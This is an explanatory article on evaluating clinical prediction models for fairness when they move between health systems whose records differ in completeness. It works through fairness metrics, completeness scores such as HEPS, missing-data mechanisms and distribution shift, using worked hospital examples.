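# Checking clinical prediction models for fairness across health systems with complete and incomplete records

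## What does it mean to check a clinical model for fairness in two health systems?

A clinical prediction model is a rule or trained algorithm that uses a patient's recorded data to estimate their risk of an outcome, such as a heart attack in the next ten years or death before discharge. These models range from short equations to machine-learning programs with a hundred or so inputs. Doctors use the estimates to decide whom to test, treat or watch more closely. Checking a model for fairness means measuring how well it works for different groups of patients, such as those defined by age, sex, ethnicity or income, and asking whether it serves some group worse. A disparity is a difference between groups in a stated measure of performance.

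Researchers usually check a model for fairness on data from the health system where they built it. Other hospitals that adopt the model have different patients and keep different records, so the fairness result may not hold there. It may not hold even in another unit of the same hospital. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, trained a model on the general intensive care units of one Boston hospital to predict stays of more than three days, then tested it on the same hospital's cardiac units. The performance gap between the sexes grew from 1% to 2.7%. The largest gap between age groups stayed at about 7%, but the model went from underserving patients aged 45 to 64 to serving them better than others.

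### One model, two hospitals

In an invented example, a well-equipped hospital network builds a model for emergency patients. The model uses a patient's age, vital signs, blood results and past diagnoses to estimate the probability that the patient will deteriorate, meaning die or need intensive care within 24 hours. If the probability reaches 20%, the decision threshold, the software flags the patient and a nurse comes to look. The network is the source system, whose data its staff used to develop the model and first check its fairness. A district hospital now wants to use the model, which makes it the target system. Nurses there keep some vital signs on paper, the laboratory runs few tests at night, and staff often never learn what happened to patients who went home. The network is data-rich and the district hospital is data-poor, though measuring how complete records are takes some work.

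In *Early prediction of in-hospital deterioration after emergency department admission*, Cheng, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied one such model in Taiwan. A similar model for ward patients, eCARTv5, has 97 inputs and is cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. In *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) tested it on 1.8 million admissions, and its performance depended heavily on the alert threshold. At a threshold of 93 on its 100-point scale, eCARTv5 flagged 51.8% of the observations that preceded a deterioration, and 9.0% of its alerts were correct. Raising the threshold to 97 reduced the first figure to 38.6% and increased the second to 14.2%.

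External validation means testing a finished model, unaltered, on data from a setting other than the one where it was developed. Kumar and Rose (2026), in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, distinguish generalizability, which concerns a target population that includes the study population, from transportability, which concerns a target population that differs from the one studied. The district hospital's question is about transportability, and the network's own fairness check cannot answer it.

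### The measures

An overall score can hide a great deal. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, give the example of a test set with 90 people from one group and 10 from another. A system that is right about all of the first and wrong about all of the second scores 90%. So evaluators count separately for each group. Suppose the network's counts for 1,000 younger and 1,000 older patients look like this:

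| | Under 65 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorated, flagged (true positives, TP) | 60 | 120 |
| Deteriorated, not flagged (false negatives, FN) | 40 | 80 |
| Stayed stable, flagged (false positives, FP) | 90 | 180 |
| Stayed stable, not flagged (true negatives, TN) | 810 | 620 |

Four measures follow directly:

| Measure | Formula | Under 65 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (true positive rate) | TP / (TP + FN) | 60% | 60% |
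| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 10% | 22.5% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 40% | 40% |
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / all | 15% | 30% |

The false negative rate is one minus sensitivity, and specificity is one minus the false positive rate.

This model is fair to older patients by some definitions but not others. It is equally likely to flag older and younger patients who will deteriorate. It also satisfies predictive parity, because flagged patients in both groups are equally likely to deteriorate. But among patients who will stay stable, it is more than twice as likely to flag the older ones, so it fails equalized odds, which requires equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates. It also fails demographic parity, which requires the model to flag the same share of each group.

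That last failure is not much of a concern here, because older patients in the table deteriorate twice as often. As *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (2019) points out, demographic parity rules out even an ideal predictor when group and outcome are correlated. Demographic parity is still useful when the recorded outcomes are suspect, because checking it requires no outcome data.

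There are many more measures. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, found 63, of which 19 had health care explicitly in view. They advise against equalized odds as a single combined figure, because nobody has settled how to add the two rates together, and prefer that evaluators report them side by side. They are warmer towards net benefit, which charges a model for its false alarms:

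net benefit = sensitivity × *p* − false positive rate × (1 − *p*) × *w*

Here *p* is the share of the group with the outcome and *w* is the odds at the threshold, which is 0.25 for a threshold of 20%. Per 1,000 patients, the formula gives 60 − 90 × 0.25 = 37.5 for the younger group and 120 − 180 × 0.25 = 75 for the older group. The younger group's figure is lower because fewer of its members stood to benefit, so it is not a sign that the group was neglected.

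Two further measures use the predicted probabilities directly, without a threshold. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In each group, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk should deteriorate. If the probabilities for the 1,000 older patients add up to 160 expected deteriorations and 200 occur, the ratio of observed to expected is 1.25 and the model underestimates their risk. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) also recommends plotting calibration across the whole range of predictions, because a good average can hide errors at low or high predicted risks.

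The other measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* that an AUROC computed within a group ignores how its members rank against everyone else. A model could rank patients perfectly within both the younger and older groups, yet place every older patient below every younger one. Both AUROCs would be 1, but a nurse working down the list would reach the older patients last. Matos and colleagues therefore recommend comparing AUROCs only alongside a calibration measure.

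### Why the measures conflict

The uneven false positive rates in the table are not a slip that better engineering would remove. The dispute that made this clear concerned COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending for US courts. Its critics showed that error rates differed between Black and white defendants; its defenders showed that it was calibrated for both. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how both sides could be right with one identity:

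false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × sensitivity

If two groups have the same PPV and the same sensitivity but different outcome rates *p*, their false positive rates must differ (unless every alert is right). *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) explains that the measures divide the same errors by different totals. In the table, the older group's 180 false alarms are 60% of its 300 alerts, and the younger group's 90 are 60% of its 150. As shares of the patients in each group who stayed stable, they are 22.5% and 10%.

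*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves the result for calibration itself, using average scores instead of error rates. If a model is calibrated in each group, and the average score is the same across groups both for patients with the outcome (*m*₁) and for patients without it (*m*₀), then either prediction is perfect or the groups have equal outcome rates. This follows because the mean predicted risk in a calibrated model equals the outcome rate *p*, so *p* = *p* × *m*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *m*₀. Solving for *p* gives *p* = *m*₀ / (1 − *m*₁ + *m*₀). Two groups with the same *m*₁ and *m*₀ must therefore have the same *p*, unless *m*₁ is 1 and *m*₀ is 0, which is perfect prediction.

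*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) offers a partial solution by keeping the score calibrated and imposing equal error rates on the separate step that turns scores into classifications. By Chouldechova's identity, a flagged patient's chance of having the outcome then differs between groups. If both groups in the table had a 10% false positive rate and 60% sensitivity, the older patients would have 80 false alarms and a PPV of 60%, compared with 40% for the younger patients.

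A gap between groups on some measure does not prove that a model is bad. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible predictor will generally perform unequally across groups when the groups differ. This matters when comparing two hospitals because outcome rates differ between hospitals too. A model can be calibrated for every group at both hospitals and still have different error-rate gaps at each.

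### Fair within a site, fair between sites

Authors often conflate two questions: whether the model serves the groups at a given site equally well, and whether it serves patients equally well whichever site they attend. Suppose sensitivity is 60% for both age groups in the network and 40% for both in the district hospital. The disparity between age groups is zero at each site, so fairness within sites has carried over from the network to the hospital. But the model does not serve patients equally well across sites, because it misses three in five deteriorating patients at the district hospital and two in five in the network.

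Pooling the sites can make a difference between hospitals look like a difference between age groups. Suppose the model's sensitivity is 60% in the network and 40% at the district hospital, regardless of age. If 900 of the network's 1,000 deteriorating patients are young and 900 of the district hospital's 1,000 are old, pooled sensitivity is 58% for the young and 42% for the old. The pooled data show a 16-point gap between age groups even though neither hospital has one.

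In the retrospective test of eCARTv5, AUROC ranged from 0.807 to 0.872 across the three health systems, but with the systems pooled it was nearly equal for Black patients (0.831) and white patients (0.833). The pooled result is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show whether AUROC was similar for both groups within each system. The system with the lowest AUROC also had more missing data on respiratory rate trends, and the model's most important input was the highest respiratory rate of the past day. Missing data may therefore have lowered AUROC there, but this is uncertain because patients also differed between the systems and, as Riley and colleagues note, AUROC depends on the mix of patients.

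When health administrators measure quality of care, they have for some time separated comparisons within a facility from comparisons across facilities. A presentation by the Quality Reporting Center (2024) describes two methods that the US Medicare agency uses. The Within-Facility Method compares patients who qualify for both Medicare and Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, with other patients at the same facility. The Across-Facility Method compares those patients' outcomes at one facility with a national average. A hospital could do well on one and badly on the other. For prediction models, Matos and colleagues favour a minimum acceptable performance for every group over insisting on parity whatever the consequences. The same minimum extends naturally to sites, so a model that failed every group equally at a target hospital would not pass there.

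### Distribution shift

Write *A* for a patient's group, *X* for the predictors and *Y* for the outcome. Distribution shift is any difference between source and target in the joint distribution of the three, which factors as

*P*(*A*, *X*, *Y*) = *P*(*A*) × *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*Y* | *X*, *A*)

The first two factors describe who the patients are. The district hospital may have more older patients, and its patients may arrive later in their illness. The third factor describes how predictors relate to outcomes. For example, the same fast pulse may be a worse sign where antibiotics take six hours to arrive. A third kind of difference is in how staff record the data. Evaluators see only the recorded values of *X* and *Y*, so two hospitals with identical patients and identical care can still produce different datasets.

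Schrouff and colleagues divide shifts a little differently, into demographic shift (in *A*), covariate shift (in *X*) and label shift (in *Y*), with compound shift when several occur at once. They have no separate category for changes in recording, so a change of camera counts as covariate shift. Label shift covers both a true difference in how common a disease is and a difference in how doctors diagnose it. Combining these is awkward when a model moves to a data-poor hospital, because a difference in diagnosis may reflect how the hospital keeps records rather than how common the disease is. Whether a shift leaves a disparity unchanged depends on the measure and on the causal relationships between the variables.

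### Real and apparent change

A disparity really changes when the deployed model starts to serve some group better or worse relative to the others. If the model flags the same people and the same people deteriorate, but the evaluator's counts differ, only the measured disparity has changed.

Incomplete records can cause a real change in a model's performance or only an apparent one. Suppose nurses at the district hospital seldom enter a respiratory rate for older patients. Without it, the model flags 80 of the 200 older patients who deteriorate instead of 120, so sensitivity for that group falls from 60% to 40%. The change is real even though poor recording caused it, because 40 more people deteriorate without a flag. It would be only apparent if the model had the values at the bedside and someone lost them before the evaluation. Riley and colleagues therefore insist that the predictors in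 a validation dataset reflect what the model will have when it is used.

Missing outcomes have a different effect. Suppose the model again flags 120 of the 200 older patients who deteriorate, but 60 of the 80 it misses go home and die there without the hospital learning of it. The evaluator then counts 140 deteriorations, 120 of them flagged, and reports a sensitivity of 86% instead of 60%. Older patients appear to have gained 26 points relative to younger ones, although the model detects no more of their deteriorations than before. If the hospital instead fails to record half of all deteriorations among older patients, whether or not the model flagged them, sensitivity stays at 60% but PPV drops from 40% to 20%, and the same model seems unfair by a different measure.

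Even complete records can mislead if the recorded outcome is a proxy for something else. Matos and colleagues describe a US model that estimated patients' future health needs from their health-care costs. Black patients had had less access to care, so their care had cost less and the model understated their needs. It still performed well when tested against costs. The invented model has a milder form of this weakness, since "needs intensive care" in practice means "got an intensive care bed", and the district hospital has few of them. Even in a well-recorded setting, Churpek and colleagues could not tell which intensive care transfers staff had planned in advance.

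Accurate prediction of recorded outcomes is therefore weak evidence when the records are biased. Pfohl and colleagues stress that such errors can go undetected in observed data of any size unless the evaluator knows something about how the bias arose. At the district hospital, the evaluator needs to find out which patients are missing from the records and why.

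## What makes a health system's records complete or incomplete, and how is that measured?

Record completeness is the share of relevant care, measurements and outcomes that a record contains. Even hospitals with modern electronic records have incomplete data, and usually more is missing for some patients than for others.

### Where the gaps come from

Many gaps in a health system's records come from care that patients receive elsewhere. An American patient's family doctor and cardiologist may work in different networks and have no access to each other's records. *Assessing the quality of electronic health record data* compared the University of Florida's hospital records with claims to Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Claims are the bills that providers send to an insurer, so they cover every provider the insurer pays. The hospital records contained only 38% to 42%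 of patients' encounters (visits and hospital stays) and 68% of their deaths. For several medical conditions, the share ranged from 34% to 78%.

Some values are missing because nobody measured them. Doctors seldom order blood tests for people who seem well, and the district hospital's laboratory runs few tests at night, however ill the patients are. Other values were measured but are stored where a model can't use them. Vital signs may be on a paper chart, for example, and test results may be in another department's software.

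Diagnoses enter the record as codes, which staff choose partly for billing. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, note that the date on a diabetes code shows when the disease was diagnosed, not when it began. They also cite research in which payments for depression screening greatly increased new depression diagnoses. Two hospitals with the same patients could therefore record quite different rates of depression.

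Many patients use a health system only briefly. *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records* (Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues, 2025) examined 4 million patients at Cedars-Sinai, a medical centre in Los Angeles. Only 56% had records spanning a week or more, and 18% had records spanning six years. A short record omits later outcomes and can make an old disease look new. The University of Florida's records were 99% accurate for existing high blood pressure but 7.9% accurate for new cases, presumably because doctors elsewhere had already diagnosed many of the "new" cases.

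### Missing values carry information

A blood test is often missing because a doctor decided not to order it, and that decision is a clue to the patient's health. Agniel and colleagues studied the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each of 272 laboratory tests, they checked whether having an order for the test, whatever the result, predicted whether the patient would be alive three years later. After they adjusted for age, sex and race, an order was predictive for 233 of the tests. For 211 of those, patients with an order were more likely to die, because doctors test people they are worried about. For the other 22, which included cholesterol tests, patients with an order were less likely to die, because doctors order these tests at routine check-ups.

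The time of the order also predicted survival. Three-year survival was 85.4% for patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am and 93.0% for those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm. Few people have blood taken at 4 am unless they are seriously ill. Timing was a better predictor than the result for 118 of the 174 tests where either one improved the prediction.

These patterns reflect how two hospitals worked in 2005 and 2006, and they may not hold elsewhere. At the district hospital, a 4 am blood test may be missing only because the laboratory was closed. The missingness mechanism is the process that determines which values staff record, and for which patients. It can differ between two hospitals even if both are missing the same share of values.

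Statisticians call values *missing completely at random* if the gaps have nothing to do with the patients, as when a server fault deletes a day's results. Values are *missing at random* if the chance of a gap depends only on recorded facts, such as age. They are *missing not at random* if that chance depends on the missing value itself, as when nurses count breaths only for patients who look breathless. An evaluator cannot distinguish between the last two using the recorded data alone, and so also has to ask staff how they decide what to measure.

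### Four definitions of completeness

Whether a record is complete depends on what it is used for. If a patient has not seen a doctor in five years, their record may include all the care they received but contain almost no information about their health. Weiskopf, Hripcsak and colleagues (2013) proposed four definitions of completeness in *Defining and measuring completeness of electronic health records for secondary use*, and applied an example of each to the records of 3.9 million patients at a New York hospital.

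| Definition | What a complete record contains | Test applied | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Everything that staff observed | At least one visit with a written note | 18.5% |
| Breadth | Every type of data needed | Date of birth, sex, and at least one diagnosis, laboratory result and medication order | 11.4% |
| Density | Enough data points over time | At least 15 laboratory results or medication orders, after an adjustment for uneven spacing | 11.8% |
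| Predictive | Enough to predict something of interest | A correct prediction of whether the patient would have a gap of 180 days or more | 8.4% |

Only 0.6% of the records passed all four tests, so the choice of definition changes which patients count as having complete records, as well as how many. *Digital Health Data Quality Issues*, a systematic review, found that researchers accept the four definitions but rarely examine them separately. Breadth matters most for the invented emergency model, which needs vital signs, blood results and past diagnoses soon after the patient arrives. A ward model that uses trends in respiratory rate also needs density.

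Completeness also changes over time. In the New York data, fewer than a quarter of all visits since 1986 had a note, but 98.6% of inpatient visits in the latest year did. *Fitness of EHR Data for Secondary Use* describes similar gains in documentation and breadth at Ochsner, another large American health system. Even if a source system had complete records when its model was deployed, its records may have been incomplete for part of the period the training data covers.

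### Scoring records against claims

Data continuity is the share of a patient's encounters that one record system captures, usually judged against insurance claims. A common score is the Mean Proportion of Encounters Captured (MPEC):

MPEC = (OE / OC + IE / IC) / 2

OE and OC are the numbers of outpatient encounters in the electronic record and in the claims, and IE and IC are the same for inpatient encounters. MPEC is undefined for anyone whose claims include no hospital stay, because IC is then zero. The Harmonized Encounter Proportion Score (HEPS) deals with this by using whichever ratio exists:

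| Care that appears in the claims | HEPS |
|---|---|
| Outpatient and inpatient | (OE / OC + IE / IC) / 2 |
| Outpatient only | OE / OC |
| Inpatient only | IE / IC |
| None | −1, a code for "no score" |

If a patient's record contains 8 of 20 outpatient visits and 1 of 2 hospital stays, MPEC and HEPS are both (0.40 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.45. If a second patient's record also contains 8 of 20 outpatient visits but the patient had no hospital stays, MPEC is undefined and HEPS is 0.40.

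Both scores give a single hospital stay as much weight as a year of outpatient visits. One hospital stay would raise the second patient's HEPS to 0.70 if the record included the stay and lower it to 0.20 if it didn't.

In *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model to identify patients*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026) used HEPS to assess how much continuity is enough. They linked electronic records from OneFlorida+, a research network of Florida health systems, to Medicaid claims. The average HEPS was 20%, and 92% of patients scored below 50%. For 42 clinical variables (30 chronic conditions and 12 common medications), they then compared what the electronic records showed with and without the linked claims.

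The team used the standardized difference, which is the gap between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. For patients with a HEPS below 10%, the difference averaged 0.29 for conditions and 0.32 for medications. It fell below 0.10, the usual limit for an acceptable difference, at a HEPS of about 30%, so the team defined "high continuity" as a HEPS of 30% or more.

That limit still allows records to miss a large share of cases, especially for rare conditions. If 30% of patients have a condition, the electronic records could show it in only 25.6% of all patients and still pass, missing about one case in seven. If 5% have it, the records could show it in 3.1% and pass, missing nearly two in five. Gaps of this size may be tolerable for a researcher adjusting for background illness, but much less so for an evaluator who needs to count outcomes.

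### Predicting whose record is complete

Most hospitals cannot link their records to claims, so Lee and colleagues trained a model to predict high continuity from the electronic record alone. They developed it on 5,462 patients from 2015 to 2019 and tested it on 3,364 from 2020 to 2023. The best version had an AUROC of 0.77. Judging by its other scores, a little under half of the patients it selects have high continuity. Its strongest inputs included the number of outpatient visits and whether the record contained a body mass index. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot reliably distinguish a patient who goes elsewhere for care from a healthy one who rarely needs any.

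The model also had a disparity of its own. A false negative here is a patient with high continuity whom the model classes as low, and whom a researcher would therefore leave out for no good reason. The rate was 60% for Hispanic patients and 35% for white patients. The team tried a repair called adversarial debiasing, which trains a second model to guess a patient's ethnicity from the first model's output and penalizes the first model when the guesses succeed. They ran it separately for each pair of groups:

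| False negative rate | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic patients | 60% | 46% |
| White patients, same comparison | 35% | 50% |
| Black patients | 25% | 50% |
| White patients, same comparison | 35% | 53% |

The repair closed the gaps but made the model much worse for white and Black patients. The false-negative rate fell by 14 points for Hispanic patients, but it rose by 15 points for white patients and doubled for Black patients, whom the original model had served best. A version with fewer inputs did better for Hispanic patients, lowering their rate from 52% to 25% with little change for white patients. The authors warn that targeting false negatives alone may increase false positives.

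For external validation, Lee and colleagues applied the Florida model without adjustment to 14,567 patients in Louisiana, whose records they had linked to claims from a commercial insurer. These patients were healthier; 5% had type 2 diabetes, compared with 33% of the Florida training group. The threshold was again 30%, and the AUROC was 0.74 to 0.76 with the full set of inputs and 0.81 with a smaller set. The abstract describes the model as fair in Louisiana too, but the main text gives false negative rates by group only for Florida. Any estimate for Hispanic patients in Louisiana would be imprecise, because there were only 491 of them and the rate is calculated only from those with high continuity.

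The reference standard has more basic problems. The team excluded everyone with a HEPS of zero, which removed patients whose claims showed care that the electronic record had missed entirely. Those are the least complete records, so the true average is below 20%. Claims also omit care for uninsured people and care that patients pay for out of pocket. In a clinic that treats many uninsured people, the score could therefore be wrong in two ways. A cash visit to another clinic would appear in neither source, while a cash visit to this one would, as the formula is written, add to the numerator but not the denominator. Lee and colleagues note that care outside the claims may be more closely tied to ethnicity in such clinics.

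No single racial or ethnic group consistently has the most complete records. In the Florida data, 28% of Black patients, 25% of white patients and 17% of Hispanic patients had high continuity (the article's text lists white patients as highest, but its own counts do not support this). In Louisiana, Hispanic patients had the highest share. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of electronic health records (EHR) data continuity*, studied Floridians with type 2 diabetes and used an MPEC threshold of 20%. They found high continuity in 39% of Hispanic patients, 35% of Black patients and 20% of white patients. Insurance explains part of this difference, since the share was 40% under Medicaid and 11% under Medicare. Evaluators therefore have to measure continuity by group at each site.

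### What happens when researchers keep only complete records

Researchers often deal with incomplete records by filtering them, for example by keeping only patients with at least one visit a year. *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"* (Weber, Adams and colleagues, 2017) tested 16 such filters, in every combination, on 12 million patients at seven health systems. The filters could shrink a sample drastically, and they tended to keep sicker patients, who seek care more often.

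Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, measured how the amount of data in patients' records varied with illness. Among 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia, those in class four of a standard physical health scale had five times as many days with laboratory results, and nearly seven times as many days with medication orders, as those in class one, the healthiest.

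Filters also change the ethnic mix of the patients who remain. Acitores Cortina and colleagues applied 19 filters, one at a time, to four databases. At Cedars-Sinai, 16 of the 19 removed a significantly larger share of Black patients than of white patients. The effect was much weaker in All of Us, a national research programme that deliberately recruits from under-represented groups. The direction of the effect was fairly consistent, but with millions of patients, even trivial differences are statistically significant, and some of the filters, such as age limits, have little to do with completeness.

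In the Florida data, keeping only patients with a HEPS of 30% or more would cut the Hispanic share of the sample from 26% to 19%. Using the unrepaired model to choose those patients would be worse. For every 100 Hispanic patients, it would find about 7 of the roughly 17 with high continuity, compared with about 16 of the roughly 25 for every 100 white patients.

Filtering out incomplete records can also hide a real disparity from a fairness check. In the earlier example, the model flagged only 80 of the district hospital's 200 deteriorating older patients because respiratory rates were missing. Suppose 100 of the 200 had a recorded rate, and the model flagged 60 of them. An evaluator who dropped the incomplete records would report a sensitivity of 60%, the same as for younger patients, instead of 40%. Filters can show how a model performs when it has full information, but the hospital will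 use the model on all its patients. Huang and colleagues found that performance differs a great deal between high-continuity and low-continuity patients.

### Measuring completeness without claims

Linking records to claims works best where one insurer pays for most care. *Continuity and Completeness of Electronic Health Record Data* describes a comparison of records with claims in Taiwan, which has national health insurance. The district hospital has no claims data, so its evaluator must start with the records.

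The simplest measure is the share of patients who have any recorded value for a given item. *Evaluation of data completeness in the electronic health record* used this measure to judge whether hospital data could help recruit patients for clinical trials. For a fairness check, the evaluator would calculate it for every input to the model, separately by group and by time of day, before computing the model's sensitivity. This could reveal gaps such as a respiratory rate being recorded for 85% of younger patients and 50% of older patients.

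A hospital can also compare its patients' records with each other. In *An Alternative Metric for EHR Data Completeness*, Ostchega, Spotnitz and colleagues used the participants with the most complete records to work out how often entries should appear, then estimated completeness for everyone else. People with the fullest records are often the sickest, so this method may make healthy patients' records look less complete than they are. *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* suggests favouring patients who get their primary care from the same organization, and considering how many competitors operate nearby. Like other filters, this tends to select less healthy people.

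None of these methods can distinguish care that never happened from care that nobody recorded. In *From Manual Search to Artificial Intelligence*, 29.7% of diagnosed patients had no recorded prescription for their condition, and without outside prescribing data the researchers could not tell whether those patients had gone untreated. In *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records (EHRs)*, a project that ran until 2024, Harvard's Weber Lab planned to test filters for this problem using national claims, where the whole history is known. The researchers would split the claims by provider to imitate the gaps in a single hospital's records, then check whether the filters picked out the patients with the fewest gaps. The result could help a researcher choose a filter, but it might not apply in a country where people use health care differently.

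The district hospital could use its own paper records, which would be cheaper. Staff could draw a random sample of a few hundred patients from each age group, pull their charts and the ward registers, and count how many vital signs and deaths were never entered in the electronic record. They could also telephone the families of patients who went home. Even a small sample would give the evaluator an estimate of what is missing for each group that does not depend on the electronic record, which no filter or score can provide.

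## Why can disparities change when the patients change?

Even if the district hospital kept records as complete as the network's and used the same model at the same threshold, a fairness result from one might not hold at the other. Their disparities could differ because a model's performance for a group depends on which members of the group fall ill, and how badly.

### Mild and severe cases

Suppose a model catches 50% of the mild cases of a disease and 90% of the severe ones, whichever group a patient belongs to. In the source system, half of each group's cases are mild. In the target system, the comparison group still has this mix, but 80% of group B's cases are mild.

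| | Share of cases that are mild | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Source, both groups | 50% | 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70% |
| Target, comparison group | 50% | 70% |
| Target, group B | 80% | 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% |

The model is unchanged, and it still catches the same share of group B's mild cases and the same share of its severe cases. Yet a 12-point gap has opened. The model now misses 42 of every 100 members of group B who have the disease, up from 30.

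The mix of patients can differ between hospitals for ordinary reasons. Members of group B may live closer to the target hospital and come in earlier. The source hospital may also be the unusual one. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gives the example of a group that doctors systematically diagnose late, so its disease looks more severe on a chest X-ray. A model trained on these patients would detect that group's cases easily, but would do worse wherever doctors diagnosed the group earlier.

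Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect and have written about it since 1978. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that most diseases are a matter of degree and that tests mainly misclassify people near the cut-off. It gives the hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection. The test's sensitivity and specificity are both 97% in a study of 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from its orthopaedic clinic. In a study of the general population, they are 72% and 92%. If 10% of a family doctor's patients with these symptoms have the infection, a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of being infected according to the hospital figures, but a 50% chance according to the population figures.

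The accuracy of real tests also varies between groups of patients. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, a third of which found that sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with how common the disease was. They also cite an exercise test for coronary artery disease, in which a positive result multiplied the odds of disease by 17 in people with lower blood pressure but by only 3.8 in people with higher blood pressure. If high blood pressure is more common in one group at the target than at the source, the test will be less informative for that group at the target.

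### Adding the site to a causal graph

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Schrouff and colleagues add a site variable, *S*, which is 0 for the source and 1 for the target. An arrow from *S* to another variable means that the variable's distribution may differ between the sites, even among patients who are alike in its other causes. Leaving out the arrow is a stronger assumption, because it means that the distribution among such patients is the same at both sites, and somebody who knows both hospitals has to defend it.

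With recording held fixed, the arrows represent the differences between the two invented hospitals. *S* → *A* represents more older patients, *S* → *X* represents patients arriving later, and *S* → *Y* represents slower antibiotic treatment.

*Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2021) shows which independences in such a graph keep a model's error and fairness gaps the same across sites. Schrouff and colleagues adopted these conditions. *V* denotes the model's inputs, which may or may not include the patient's group.

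| What stays the same | Condition | What it means | A clinical change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification error at given inputs | *Y* is independent of *S* given *V* | Patients with the same inputs have the same risk at both sites | Treatment is slower, or a condition that the model has no input for, such as malnutrition, is more common |
| Demographic parity gap | *V* is independent of *S* given *A* | Each group has the same mix of inputs at both sites | Older patients come in later, with worse vital signs, so the model flags more of them |
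| Equalized odds gap | *V* is independent of *S* given *Y* and *A* | In each group, the patients who will deteriorate have the same mix of inputs at both sites, and so do those who will stay stable | More of one group's cases are mild, or chronic lung disease makes more of its stable patients breathe fast |

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If 80% of the cases in both groups were mild at the target, the condition for equalized odds would fail, but both sensitivities would fall to 58% and the gap would still be zero. A gap can stay the same by luck in this way, but this isn't something to rely on.

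A change in the size of the groups does not by itself change the disparities. If the district hospital has more patients over 65 but they resemble the network's, neither gap changes. But "65 and over" is a broad group, and if most of the district hospital's older patients are in their eighties, the mix within the group has changed as well.

The condition for classification error guarantees less than it seems to. It fixes the error among patients with the same inputs, and the average error can still move. If a model is wrong about 10% of clear-cut patients and 40% of borderline ones, its average error is 16% where a fifth of patients are borderline and 25% where half are. Singh and colleagues show how to calculate the second figure without any outcomes from the target. The evaluator counts each source patient in proportion to how much more common their inputs are at the target:

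weight = *P*(*V* | *S* = 1) / *P*(*V* | *S* = 0)

For a model that uses the patient's group, the conditions for error and for equalized odds can hold together only if nothing but the size of the groups differs. Bayes' rule shows why:

odds of the outcome given the inputs = odds of the outcome in the group × *P*(inputs | outcome, group) / *P*(inputs | no outcome, group)

The error condition fixes the left-hand side, and the equalized odds condition fixes the ratio on the right, so the group's overall odds must also be the same at both sites. If those odds differ, the evaluator loses at least one of the two guarantees.

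Stable accuracy does not guarantee fairness. Singh and colleagues simulated a flu classifier for use at several sites that differed in their age mix and in how well they measured temperature. Leaving temperature out kept the classifier accurate as the differences between sites grew, but this version violated equalized odds more than the one that included temperature.

An evaluator can check the demographic parity condition using only the inputs and groups of the target's patients. The other two conditions involve *Y*, so checking them requires recorded outcomes from the target. Until those outcomes are available, evaluators have to judge these two conditions from what clinicians know about the source and target populations.

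### When only the outcome rate changes

Illness might become more common in one group without looking any different. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that the equalized odds gap then carries over exactly. Sensitivity concerns only patients with the outcome and the false positive rate only patients without it, so the balance between the two kinds of patient does not matter. Measures that mix them do change. PPV rises with *p*, by Chouldechova's identity, and the share flagged changes too:

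share flagged = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate

In the invented network, 20% of older patients deteriorate, and the model has a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 22.5% for them. If 30% of older patients deteriorate at the district hospital and nothing else differs, the model flags 33.75% of them instead of 30%, and their PPV rises from 40% to 53%. The PPV for younger patients stays at 40%. An evaluator would find a new 13-point disparity by comparing PPVs but no change by comparing sensitivities.

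Demographic parity is especially easy to lose when outcome rates change. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a model that does better than chance in both groups cannot satisfy it at two sites with different outcome rates, unless the changes in the two groups offset each other exactly. In the invented model, sensitivity exceeds the false positive rate by 50 points for younger patients and 37.5 points for older ones. A 3-point rise in the younger group's outcome rate would therefore change the gap in flagging rates unless the older group's outcome rate rose by 4 points.

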